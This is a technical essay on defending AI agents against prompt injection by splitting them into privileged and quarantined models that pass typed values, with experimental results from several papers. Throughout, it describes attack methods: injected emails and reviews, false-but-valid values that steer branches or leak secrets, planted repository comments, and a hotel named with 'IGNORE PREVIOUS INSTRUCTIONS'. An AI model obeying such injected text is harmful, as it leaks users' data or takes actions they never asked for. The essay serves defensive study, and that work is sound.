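The hotel website in the audit kept special requests away from its model by leaving them for staff. A second model could read each note and reduce it to values from the developer's list, such as "needs a cot" or "arriving late". The guest could then write freely, and the model that suggests extras would still receive only those values. An attacker's text would reach the second model, but that model could only choose values from the list.

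### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send or delete email. The quarantined model reads anything an outsider might have written and has no tools. Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment", so the rest of the system must stay safe if it does.

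Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, carries messages between the two. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
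5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the text.

$VAR1 and $VAR2 are opaque variables, which FIDES also uses. An email containing "delete all my messages" might spoil the summary, but its text never reaches the model that can delete messages.

The user does see the summary, so an attacker could use it to trick the user into pasting private data into a website. Willison calls his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets the privileged model see untrusted text.

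### When the next action depends on the text

Opaque variables work if the privileged model can choose its actions without access to their contents. It can display a summary without reading it, but it can't fix a bug without reading the report. An agent told only that a bug report is stored in $VAR1 would have to guess which of perhaps thousands of files to change.

The text can also cause harm when the privileged model doesn't need to read it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the Google DeepMind team behind CaMeL found in Willison's own design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model extract the address. Someone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined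 model extract their own address instead, and the assistant then sends them the document.

CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from. If the address came from untrusted notes and isn't one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user to approve it before sending anything.

Willison's 2023 post already partly answered the bug-fixing problem. He allowed one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output must never reach the privileged model. If the quarantined model assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, software can check that the output is in that set and then pass it to the privileged model.

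### The four permitted types

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, by Dennis Jacob and colleagues (first posted in September 2025), develops this exception into a general method. The quarantined model can send the privileged model integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans and enums. The only text it can send is what the developer has listed in an enum, though it can still store other text in opaque variables.

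The values it sends form a handoff, which can have several fields and can include short lists.

Structured output can enforce the schema by restricting which tokens the model can produce, as in FIDES. If a field accepts only "bug", "question" or "duplicate", the software blocks "ignore" even if the attacker's text makes it the model's most likely next word. The developer should still check the finished reply in ordinary code, since a provider's structured output may enforce a number's type but not its range.

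A schema should also let the quarantined model report that the text doesn't contain the answer. *SPA* (2026), a similar design for agents that keep working across many requests, tells the quarantined model to return a failure value if the schema has one. Without one, a model that must return a Boolean has to answer yes or no even if the email never mentions the matter. Adding "not stated" as a third option increases the capacity from 1 bit to 1.6 bits.

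Other two-model designs let prose through. One defence in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of systems with several agents, has the quarantined model write a summary for the privileged model. The prompt tells the quarantined model not to repeat untrusted web addresses or anything that looks like an instruction. The defence works only if the quarantined model still follows its prompt after reading the attacker's text.

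### Three agents, with and without handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a version with typed handoffs, and wrote one fixed injection for each.

The first agent shops on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no reviews, so the team generated some with GPT-4o. In the defended version, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

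In this test, the attacker adds a false warning to one of the right product's reviews to stop the agent from buying it. The team ran each of 500 shopping instructions five times and counted a success only if three runs gave the same result. The attack success rate covers only the products that the agent chose correctly without an attack.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. The team invented 200 people, each with a one-week calendar, and put them into 100 pairs. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the other person's replies into a list of time slots and stores details such as the location in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the slots with the user's calendar, then either proposes other times or books the meeting. The attacker replies with a request for the whole calendar. The team put a marker phrase in every event's description and counted an attack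 as successful if the agent sent an email containing that phrase.

The third agent fixes bugs. The team used 180 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark that runs software tests on each proposed fix. The injection, added to the end of the bug report, asked the agent to create an unrelated file. The defended version has four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region has a file number, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".
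2. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses these values and a clean copy of the code to write three possible repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the typed values and that plan, and writes the fix.

The table gives the percentages for all three agents. The team measured the tasks completed without any attack taking place.

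| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, ordinary | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The gains in the first two rows amount to three more shopping instructions out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, so they are probably due to chance. The bug-fixing agent made 81 successful repairs, down from 123.

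The zeros in the last column are expected from this design, because the privileged agent never received the injected text. They are weaker evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who understands it. None of the three injections tried the obvious attack on this design, which is to make the quarantined model return a particular false value.

### Why only the bug fixer lost much

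A reply about a meeting often contains only one fact that the agent needs. For example, "Could we make it Thursday at three? My train doesn't get in until two" becomes "Thursday 15:00", which is enough to book the slot.

The shopping agent may not have needed the reviews. Each instruction asks for a product with certain features at a certain price, which the agent can check on the rest of the page. The team added the reviews to a benchmark that had worked without them, and didn't test an agent that ignored them. The result therefore shows that the two scores did no harm, but not that they can replace the text of the reviews. A real shopper might want to know that a shoe runs small, which neither score can convey.

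A bug report is different because it often describes the correct behaviour. Suppose a report says that a search function returns nothing when it finds no matches, and should return an empty list. The handoff can convey the type of bug ("missing or incorrect return value"), that the fix is small, the file and the line range (40 to 52), but not that the function should return an empty list. The planner has to infer that from the surrounding code or guess, and the benchmark's tests may reject a reasonable guess.

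The judge recovers some of this lost information. Its input includes the report, so it can pick a plan that proposes an empty list if one of the three does. If none does, the judge has no way to indicate what is missing.

Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in bug reports. They consider 45% substantial, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 48% on SWE-bench Lite without a defence. But a developer choosing between the two designs would compare them on the same model, and GPT-5.2 fixed 42 more bugs when it could read the report.

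A larger schema would help with some reports. An enum for the expected result, with the values "empty list", "zero", "error" and "other", would add two bits and handle the example above. But the next report might be about a date format, which would need another field. The team tested extensively on 52 cases before settling on its schema, and suggests automating this work.

### How much each handoff can carry

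The handoffs differ greatly in capacity. The calendar has 63 one-hour slots, nine on each of seven days. For the bug fixer, the table assumes a project with 5,000 files of 1,000 lines each.

| What the quarantined model returns | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores for one review | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| One meeting slot | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Up to three meeting slots, in order | about 254,000 | 18 bits |
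| Bug category and size of fix | 156 | 7.3 bits |
| Judge's choice of plan | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One code region | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | 34 bits |
| Category, size and five code regions | about 5 × 10⁵³ | 178 bits |

For a product with 100 reviews, the separate scores carry 692 bits. If ordinary code computes the medians and the model receives only those, the scores carry at most 8.8 bits however many reviews there are. (The median of an even number of scores can end in a half, so each has 21 possible values.)

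The code regions are typed but not low-cardinality. Five of them, together with the category and size, carry more information than the 20 slots filled from a 100-word menu in the earlier example. The figure also assumes that software checks each line number against the length of the file. If the fields accept any 64-bit integer, the two line numbers in a single region carry 128 bits.

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain an injected command because a command requires free text. That holds for a score from 0 to 10, but a large integer can encode a word such as "override". A coding agent is still unlikely to treat a line number as a command, because it uses line numbers to open files.

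The lists also need firmer limits. The paper's general rule is to keep lists short, but in both the calendar and bug-fixing designs, the quarantined agent chooses the length, with no stated maximum. An attacker who controls that agent would therefore also control the length. A cap in the schema, such as three slots or five regions, would fix this.

### False but valid values

An injection can still make the quarantined model return any value the schema permits. An attacker can also deceive the model with ordinary lies. In both cases the value passes every check, because software can confirm that a score is between 0 and 10 but not that it is fair. Jacob and colleagues treat deception as a separate problem from prompt injection and say that their method doesn't prevent deception.

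Using the median limits how much one malicious review can shift the overall score. Suppose a product has nine honest reviews with support scores of 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, which have a median of 8. If an attacker adds one review and gets it scored as 0, the median falls to 7.5. With four such reviews it falls to 6, and with ten it falls to 0. The average would fall from about 7.2 to 6.5 after one such review.

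An attacker can get a low score without an injection, because a model working as intended will give one to a fake review that says "broke on the first day". Before the handoff was added, a single review could make the agent abandon the product. Now an injection can do roughly as much harm as a dishonest review, which online shops already have to deal with.

The damage is greater when one value decides what happens next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. A privileged model writes a complete plan, with about 40 branches on average, before any model looks at the screen. At many of these branches, quarantined models examine the screen and return a Boolean, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

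An attacker who controls an advertisement on the page can't add an action to the plan, but can make the quarantined models return a false value. The agent can then take a branch intended for another situation and end up on a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering. They tried two checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and the other using a different model to confirm the result. The checks caught only some attacks, and making them stricter produced more false alarms.

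A false value can also leak a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this for an agent whose quarantined model reads both the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. The email can make the model answer 1 if the notes contain a certain value and 0 if they don't, so the attacker learns whether the value is there. Labels that mark the notes as private don't prevent this if they track only where data is copied, because neither number is copied from the notes, which affect only the choice between them.

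The simplest precaution is to keep secrets away from the quarantined model. In the Berkeley calendar agent, for example, the quarantined model reads the emails but not the user's calendar. A recipient can still learn when the user is free by proposing times and seeing which the agent accepts. Dongol wouldn't count that as a failure, because the proposed security test compares the agent with one that never follows injected instructions, and that agent would reveal the same free times while arranging a meeting.

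### Free text that the privileged agent still reads

The guarantee also depends on converting all untrusted text into typed values. In the shopping test, the quarantined model handles only the reviews, while the privileged agent reads the rest of the product page directly. On a real marketplace, sellers write the titles and descriptions, so a dishonest seller could put an injection there. The developer would need to convert the titles and descriptions too, but they contain the details the agent needs to match a product to the user's request.

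In the calendar design, the system copies the meeting details from the opaque variable into the user's calendar, which the privileged agent can read. The next time the user asks for a meeting, the agent may therefore read a description that an earlier recipient wrote. The experiment wouldn't have revealed this because it ran one email exchange per pair. The developer could prevent this by giving the agent only a list of free slots.

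The bug fixer treats the repository as trusted and lets its planner and privileged agent read the code directly, including comments and test files. In an open-source project, outsiders write many of these, and a maintainer checking a contribution for bugs might not notice a comment aimed at a language model. An attacker who got such a comment accepted could then file a bug report that leads the quarantined agent to name the file containing it. In a project of 5,000 files, a file number carries only 12.3 bits, but it can direct the privileged agent to the attacker's text.

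File and folder names have the same weakness as the project names in the previous section, because the software replaces each file number with the file's path before the planner reads it.

The bug fixer's quarantined agent can also do more than Willison's quarantined model. It is a modified coding agent that explores the repository with shell commands, so an injection can make it run the attacker's commands. The team runs agents in isolated containers and gives the privileged agent a fresh copy of the code. A company that adopted the design would have to keep passwords and publishing credentials out of the quarantined agent's container and discard everything in it afterwards. The attack on Cline succeeded partly because files passed from one job to another.

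### Why a JSON summary is not a typed handoff

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an email assistant into an agent that reads messages and an agent that can send them. The reading agent passes the sending agent a JSON object containing the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. At least the last three can hold sentences, so they leave the same gap as the free-text "notes" field described earlier.

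They tested it with 649 injections that had already worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini:

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 |
| Single agent that writes a JSON summary | 92 |
| Two agents without JSON | 2 |
| Two agents with JSON | 0 |

Most of the difference came from separating the agents. The gap between 2 and 0 is too small to show that JSON helped the two-agent version.

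Injected content also appeared in 63.7% of the JSON summaries, although the second agent acted on none of it. That result depended on the agent not acting on text it had received, whereas an enum would have kept the text out. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that their defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive the summary, and they didn't test attacks designed to do so.

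### What the second model costs

A second model adds calls as well as design work. The defended shopping agent makes a quarantined call for every review, so a page with 20 reviews needs 20 extra calls. The bug fixer replaces one agent run with five: one to read the report, three to write plans and one to make the fix. The judge's comparisons add to that total. Jacob and colleagues describe the overhead as non-negligible and say it might make the method impractical for some applications.

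Foerster and colleagues measured token use for their computer-use agents. These agents also pass values such as screen coordinates, so they aren't a test of small domains. A version based on CaMeL, which plans once at the start, used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 6.57 times as many when another model checked the results. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

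The protected agents also completed fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the CaMeL agent using the same model completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Achieving the five-attempt rate in practice would require a way to recognise which attempt succeeded.

No other team seems to have repeated the three Berkeley experiments, but some of the same researchers have criticised the approach. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) write that systems which pass only restricted values, such as Booleans and enums, often suffer "severe utility degradation" and need a workflow designed by hand for each task. The developer has to decide in advance which facts will matter, but an agent fixing a bug may turn out to need a different one halfway through.

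Their alternative keeps two agents but lets the one that reads untrusted text send the other short written hints. Software limits each hint's length, and a detector checks it for injections. The agent sending the hints can see what the other has done so far, so it only needs to supply what is missing for the next step, such as "return an empty list" in the earlier example. Hu and colleagues report that this design completes more tasks than stricter forms of separation while still preventing the attacks they tried.

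The hints are free text, so this protection depends on how current models behave. Hu and colleagues found that usually only long injections work on the strongest models, and they assume that a short hint won't be enough to take one over. But a 100-character hint in a 27-symbol alphabet can carry about 475 bits, and the attack on Cline's agent fitted in the title of a GitHub issue.

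## Can two agents negotiate through a fixed vocabulary?

Most conversations about booking a trip cover the same few facts (dates, prices, room types and cancellation terms), whereas a bug report can depend on a fact that no schema anticipated. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a trip to Berlin, and the assistant has to arrange it with a travel company's agent, which writes in English. The agent quotes prices, but it may also claim that other buyers are waiting, or ask for the name of the user's employer because it might lead to a discount.

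The assistant can't plan the whole exchange in advance, as CaMeL would, because its next step depends on what the company offers. It also can't refuse every request for information, because booking a hotel requires giving dates. An attack may therefore look like an ordinary business question.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a Language Converter Firewall for this situation. A model converts each incoming message into fields from a fixed vocabulary, ordinary code checks the fields, and the assistant receives only what passes. This applies the split between a quarantined and a privileged model to a conversation. The travel company doesn't have to change its agent, which can keep writing in English. The assistant also replies in English, so the vocabulary restricts only incoming messages. A second firewall limits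 the personal data that can go out.

### Keys, values and types

The vocabulary consists of permitted keys (the names of the fields), permitted values for some keys and type constraints for the rest. These are examples from the one for travel:

| Kind of field | Key | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Enum | cancellation_policy | free, partial_fee or non_refundable |
| Number | star_rating | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
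| Format | requested_dates | Two dates joined by "to" |
| String | property_name | Any name, which an identifier then replaces |

The company's agent also uses keys to request information. It can ask for passengers' names by setting passenger_names_needed to "yes", but it can't add that the matter is urgent or ask a question that has no key.

Earlier standards for communication between software agents did not fix what a message could contain. *CoordX Types* (2026) explains that FIPA, one such standard, fixed the outer structure of a message but let each message name its own content language. Software could therefore recognise a message as a proposal without knowing what the proposal might contain.

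### One message from start to finish

In the paper's main example, the travel agent recommends two Berlin hotels for 15 to 18 March. The Marriott Potsdamer Platz has four stars, costs €145 a night with breakfast and has "a great spa", while the Hampton Inn has three stars and costs €89. The agent then mentions that the user works in technology and asks for the employer's name, because corporate rates could save 15% to 20%. It also asks for the user's budget.

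The converter turns all of this into fields, including some that it has made up for the parts that don't fit. The checker then goes through them one at a time:

| Field from the converter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| requested_dates: 15 to 18 March | Kept | Both parts are dates |
| property_name: Marriott Potsdamer Platz | Replaced with hotel_1 | The value is a string |
| star_rating: 4 | Kept | Within the range |
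| price_per_night: 145.0 | Kept | The value is a number |
| breakfast_included: yes | Kept | A permitted value |
| employer_name_needed: yes | Dropped | No such key |
| agent_note: corporate rates for tech companies | Dropped | No such key |
| persuasion_context: savings of 15–20% | Dropped | No such key |
| budget_confirmation_needed: yes | Kept | A permitted key and value |

The assistant receives two hotels with their facts and one neutral request for the budget. AI Query Layer would reject the whole message because it contains undeclared fields. Dropping only those fields makes more sense here, because even an honest company's messages will often include something that has no key.

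The request for the budget could still hurt the user. The outgoing rules for travel allow the assistant to state the budget for the current trip, and a company that knows the user can spend €2,000 has less reason to offer a package for €1,600. A developer who wanted the assistant to bargain could remove the budget key or have the assistant give a lower figure first.

### Replacing names with identifiers

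Hotel names can't come from a short list that the developer wrote, so the software stores each name and gives the assistant an identifier. A repeated name gets the same identifier, so the assistant can recognise a hotel it has already considered. When the assistant selects hotel_1 in its reply, the software replaces the identifier with "Marriott Potsdamer Platz" in the outgoing message.

A company could otherwise name a property "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS Hotel", to use the paper's example. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a similar weakness in systems where agents exchange structured messages. An attacker hides instructions in a valid message's metadata, and a filter that scans only the main content misses them. Replacing every string removes the injected text wherever the attacker puts it.

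The assistant loses any information in the name. If the user asked to avoid a certain chain, the assistant can't tell whether hotel_1 belongs to it. Ordinary code could compare the stored name with the user's list and add a yes-or-no field. The names also have to stay out of anything the assistant reads later, such as the user's calendar.

To put the names back, the paper's pseudocode searches the reply for each identifier in turn and replaces it. In a conversation with ten hotels, a plain text search for "hotel_1" would also match the start of "hotel_10" and produce "Marriott Potsdamer Platz0". Matching whole identifiers would prevent this.

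### Why security depends on the checker

The converter is a language model that reads whatever the company's agent writes, so an injection could take it over. The 2025 version of the design relied on this conversion alone. GPT-4o rewrote each message as JSON in a neutral tone, and no code checked the result against a list of allowed values. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be vulnerable, and suggested restricting its output to a closed set of types and values.

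Suppose the checker is in place and an injection makes the converter write "pay the deposit today". If the sentence is in an agent_note field, the checker drops it because that key doesn't exist. If it is in cancellation_policy, the checker drops it because it isn't one of the three values. If it is in property_name, the assistant receives only another identifier, such as hotel_3.

An attacker also gains little by taking over the converter. The company's agent wrote the entire message, so it can already get a false price into the price field by quoting one. By contrast, when a quarantined model summarises a product's reviews, an injection in one review can make the model misreport the honest ones. The converter has no user data to leak, because it receives only the current message and the vocabulary.

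Not all the fields are low-cardinality, however. Property type, stars, room type, breakfast, cancellation policy and currency together allow 3,000 combinations for one hotel, or 11.6 bits. The price is a floating-point number, and the paper's extract from the vocabulary gives it no range. If the software stores the price in the usual 64 bits, it can carry more than five times as much information as the other six fields combined. Limiting the price to whole euros from 1 to 2,000 would reduce this to 11 bits. The list of alternative dates needs a maximum length for the same reason.

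### Prices and ratings that are false but valid

A false value passes the check if it is in the right format, as with the review scores in the shopping test. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents respond to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, though by amounts that vary widely between models. A company that reports five stars instead of its true three should therefore gain some bookings.

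Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false data, such as invented offers, from the attacks they try to stop. They admit that the firewall may make this problem worse, because an invented offer looks less suspicious without the sales talk around it. They argue that those cues would help an assistant only if it could notice them without being persuaded by them. They also regard invented offers as ordinary fraud, which markets already handle with booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation systems.

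That is reasonable for a hotel on an established booking site, which can refund the customer and remove the seller. It is less reasonable for an unknown agent, and the paper accepts that future networks of agents may lack these protections. The paper suggests checking numbers against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris. The payment code can also refuse any charge above the agreed price.

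Omissions can also mislead. Suppose a company quotes €89 a night plus a compulsory €60 cleaning fee, and the vocabulary has no key for fees. The firewall removes the fee the company disclosed, so the assistant receives only the €89 and may choose that hotel over a competitor that charges €120 with no extra fee.

### How the system learns its vocabulary

Abdelnabi and colleagues generate the vocabulary by giving a model a collection of benign conversations between assistants and service agents. The prompt asks it to:

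1. Create a key for each type of information that the agents exchange.
2. List the observed values if they can be enumerated, or specify a type if they can't.
3. Use strings only for proper nouns that can't be enumerated.

A person can then review the result. The team checked that it contained few strings and recommends rejecting broad keys such as a general request for the user's details.

Learning from benign conversations means that the developer doesn't have to predict attacks. Honest travel agents in the examples don't ask for an employer's name, so that request never gets a key. The same process also excludes honest information that the examples didn't include. In the Berlin message, the Marriott's spa disappears along with the sales talk, so a user who wanted a spa might end up at the wrong hotel. The assistant gets no sign that anything is missing. If it received a count of dropped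 fields, it could at least ask the user to look at the original message.

Adding more benign examples can fill such gaps. The paper suggests taking them from early users' logs and customer-service transcripts, but these may contain messages from a hostile agent. The model could then create a key for an intrusive request, or copy an attacker's phrase into a list of permitted values. The checker would accept either every time, so a person needs to read the values as well as the keys.

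To test how much the rules depend on the examples, the team derived both the vocabulary and the outgoing rules from two of the four travel personas, then tested them on all four. With GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time for the two personas used to derive the rules and 9.1% for the other two, compared with 88.5% for all four without protection. In a smaller test, the team derived the rules from a single persona or from a quarter of the original conversations, and at most 1 of 12 privacy attacks and 1 of 12 security attacks succeeded. All the travel personas and conversations were synthetic, so real customers may differ more from one another.

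### The ConVerse tests

The main evaluation uses the benchmark from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), built for conversations between a user's assistant and an outside company's agent. It covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four user personas in each domain. The personas have emails, calendars, medical details and bank records. The company's agent has between 158 and 184 options to offer per domain, and pursues a hidden goal while helping with the task.

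The benchmark has 864 attacks. In 611 of them, the attacking agent tries to obtain private information, usually with a plausible reason. In the other 253, it tries to make the assistant misuse a tool or buy something the user doesn't want. For example, one agent argues that cancelling a user's fertility appointment would reduce stress while she looks for a house. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the attacks, the researchers checked them by hand, and another model judges whether each attack succeeds.

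The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three domains, with no protection and with both firewalls:

| Model | Privacy, unprotected | Privacy, protected | Security, unprotected | Security, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7 | 10.2 | 60.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9 | 16.8 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9 | 10.2 | 23.9 | 1.0 |

The team tested a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on travel only. Privacy attacks against it succeeded 67.2% of the time without protection and 8% to 10% with it.

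All four models date from 2025, but better models won't necessarily solve this problem. Gomaa and colleagues found that the models that planned best also tended to leak most, perhaps because they used more of the user's information.

Gomaa and Abdelnabi led the work on both the benchmark and the defence, so an independent test would be useful. The company's agent can change its wording during a conversation, but its goals are fixed in advance and it gives up after a few turns of resistance. Nasr and colleagues showed that success rates from such attacks can be misleading when the defence is a detector. This matters less for the checker, which drops an unknown key however the attacker words the message. The tests don't cover a company that knows the vocabulary and uses it to lie.

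### Separating the two firewalls

The second firewall, the Data Abstraction Firewall, sits between the user's records and the assistant. A model rewrites each record according to learned rules, so a home address becomes "Paris area", an age becomes "adult" and a passport number disappears. The model never sees the conversation, so nothing the company's agent writes can make it reveal more. Its output is still prose, though. If an attacker has emailed the user, instructions in that email could reach the assistant through the rewritten text. The design's only protection against this is the assumption that the user's records are trustworthy.

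The figures in the table come from both firewalls together and don't show how much the vocabulary contributes. The 2025 version reports separate tests of some parts, using GPT-4o and 40 runs per experiment. One assistant had an outgoing data firewall and a check on its decisions, but read the company's messages unchanged. Leaks of medical data fell from 70% to 0%, and leaks of purchase history from 42% to 2%. The success rate of an attack that tried to delete a calendar entry fell from 45% to 0%. The team found that the data firewall could prevent this attack by hiding events outside the trip. Limiting outgoing data can therefore stop many attacks without changing incoming messages.

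It did less against sales pressure. When the team also converted incoming messages, the assistant bought 0.4 extra packages per trip instead of 0.5, and failed to choose the cheapest option 0.3 times instead of 0.6. This test used the early converter, which had no checker, so the present version could have a larger effect.

A later comparison with GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how much the vocabulary contributes. The team adapted AirGapAgent, an earlier defence that either withholds a record or passes it on in full, and left incoming messages unchanged. For two travel personas, security attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time with this defence and 4.5% with both firewalls. Without protection, the rate for all four travel personas was 55.3%. Hiding irrelevant records seems to have prevented about half of the attacks, and the vocabulary probably prevented most of the others. However, the two defences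 also hide different amounts of data, so the comparison can't isolate the vocabulary's effect.

The two firewalls often block the same privacy attacks, because the vocabulary can remove a question that asks for private information and the data firewall can remove the answer. Most leaks were answers to a question, since the GPT-4o assistant rarely volunteered private information to an honest travel agent, except about health.

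### Task quality, cost and the attacks that still worked

The benchmark scores each plan by the share of required parts it includes, such as transport and accommodation, and by how well the chosen options suit the user on a ten-point scale. These are the results from the privacy tests:

| Model | Parts completed, unprotected | Parts completed, protected | Rating, unprotected | Rating, protected |
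|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 91.5% | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 99.2% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.8% | 92.9% | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Ratings rose slightly for all three models, but GPT-5 left out more parts of its plans. The drop in completeness was only about one percentage point in travel, so most of it came from insurance and real estate. All these runs included an attack, and some of the improvements may come from removing the distraction it caused.

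The scores also miss some errors. In one of the paper's examples, a diving company asks for the user's prescriptions. The vocabulary has no key for this, so the question is lost, and the assistant says the user has no special medical requirements. The user takes an antidepressant and antihistamines, which a diving company might have a good reason to ask about. The judge counted this as a success because nothing leaked. In another example, the user pays €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, a total of €320. The data firewall reported the total as €100 to €200, and the assistant asked for quotes in that range. The judge gave its handling of private data 9 out of 10.

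Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every attack that still succeeded. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant gave the right kind of information in too much detail, such as mentioning rock climbing and scuba diving when the benchmark required "high-risk adventure activities". That standard seems too strict for someone trying to book a dive. In other cases, a permitted field such as recent insurance claims included specific items and amounts from the original record. None of the failures involved bypassing the checker.

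About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were unwanted purchases, mostly in insurance. The company's agent offered a real add-on in the correct format, and the assistant accepted it. The rest were the assistant's own mistakes. When a user asked it only to tell a manager about some unavailable dates, it also included details of the holiday.

Each of the two firewalls adds one model call per turn, so a ten-turn negotiation needs 20 extra calls. These calls are kept short because neither firewall receives the conversation history. The checker takes less than a millisecond. The team used frontier models for both firewalls but expects that smaller, specially trained models could replace them.

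### Where a fixed vocabulary stops working

A fixed vocabulary limits what each message can contain, but not the order or number of messages. A travel agent could keep sending valid offers until the assistant accepts one. For high-value tasks, *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes formal protocols that also specify how an exchange proceeds. A protocol for arranging a meeting, for example, would state how many people must agree and when the agents must stop negotiating.

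Neither approach suits a general search assistant. A user might ask about a medieval treaty and then about a noise in the car, and no list of keys could cover the open text of the answers. In 2025, Abdelnabi and colleagues called sanitising input for such a system "intractable" and recommended building a vocabulary for a specific goal instead. They now say the guarantees are strongest in industries such as travel, real estate and insurance, where most values can be listed. Code generation and open-ended collaboration would need many more string fields, and replacing those strings with identifiers could remove text that the assistant needs to read.

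## What do users lose when they cannot write freely?

A fixed vocabulary suits trip booking because it can express most of what people need to tell a hotel. A vocabulary's coverage is the share of users' real requests that it can express.

A developer can estimate coverage from requests that users wrote before the menu existed. Suppose the hotel website from the earlier audit has kept the last 1,000 entries from its special-requests box, and the developer groups them by request and counts each group. Late arrival is the most common request, with 160 entries, followed by a quiet room with 110. Late check-out is tenth, with 30. The top ten requests account for 700 entries, so a menu of those ten would have 70% coverage.

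| Options on the menu | Logged requests they express | Coverage | Requests gained per added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | 70% | 70 |
| 20 | 810 | 81% | 11 |
| 60 | 900 | 90% | about 2 |
| 160 | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

The figures are hypothetical, but the pattern of a few very common requests and many rare ones is familiar. Each of the last 100 options helps one guest in a thousand. Someone has to word each option, confirm that hotels can provide it and review the phrase that goes into the prompt. Every guest has to search a longer list. Each added tick box also doubles the number of combinations to test.

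Even the 160-option menu wouldn't cover everything that guests ask for next month. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next request will be of a kind missing from the log. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the total number of requests, which here is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. The menu would therefore cover roughly 90% of new requests. A developer can check this by building the menu from half of the log and measuring its coverage on the other half.

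Entries that ask for several things are also harder for a menu to cover. "We'll need a cot, we're arriving at eleven and my son can't have feather pillows" has three parts, and the menu covers the entry only if it has an option for each. A menu with options for 90% of parts would fully cover about 73% of three-part entries, assuming the parts are independent.

Before removing the text box, the developer should measure what users would lose. Afterwards, the log will contain only menu choices, so the menu will appear to cover everything users want.

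### Refused, misfiled and shortened requests

With the 20-option menu, 190 of the 1,000 guests want something that isn't on the list. Some will give up or phone the hotel. The traveller in the first example, whose mother uses a wheelchair, would not find their request on the menu either.

When a form doesn't list what users need, some will give up and others will pick the closest option. A hotel guest who needs a fridge for insulin might tick "minibar", which may not keep medicine cold enough. Suppose 1,000 guests use the form and 190 of them need something it doesn't list. If 120 of those guests give up and 70 pick something close, the website receives 880 valid choices, of which 70, or 8%, are wrong. The operator can count the guests who abandon the form but can't tell the wrong choices from the right ones. If the form included a "none of these" option, some of the 70 would choose it, and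 the operator could count them too.

Even a request that fits can lose detail. "Arriving late" covers both 9 p.m. and 2 a.m., and the difference matters if reception closes at midnight. If 150 of the 810 covered requests lose something important, only 660 of the original 1,000 (66%) get through intact, even though coverage is 81%. Lost detail probably also explains much of the bug-fixing agent's drop from completing 68.3% of tasks to 45.0%.

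### How a list changes people's answers

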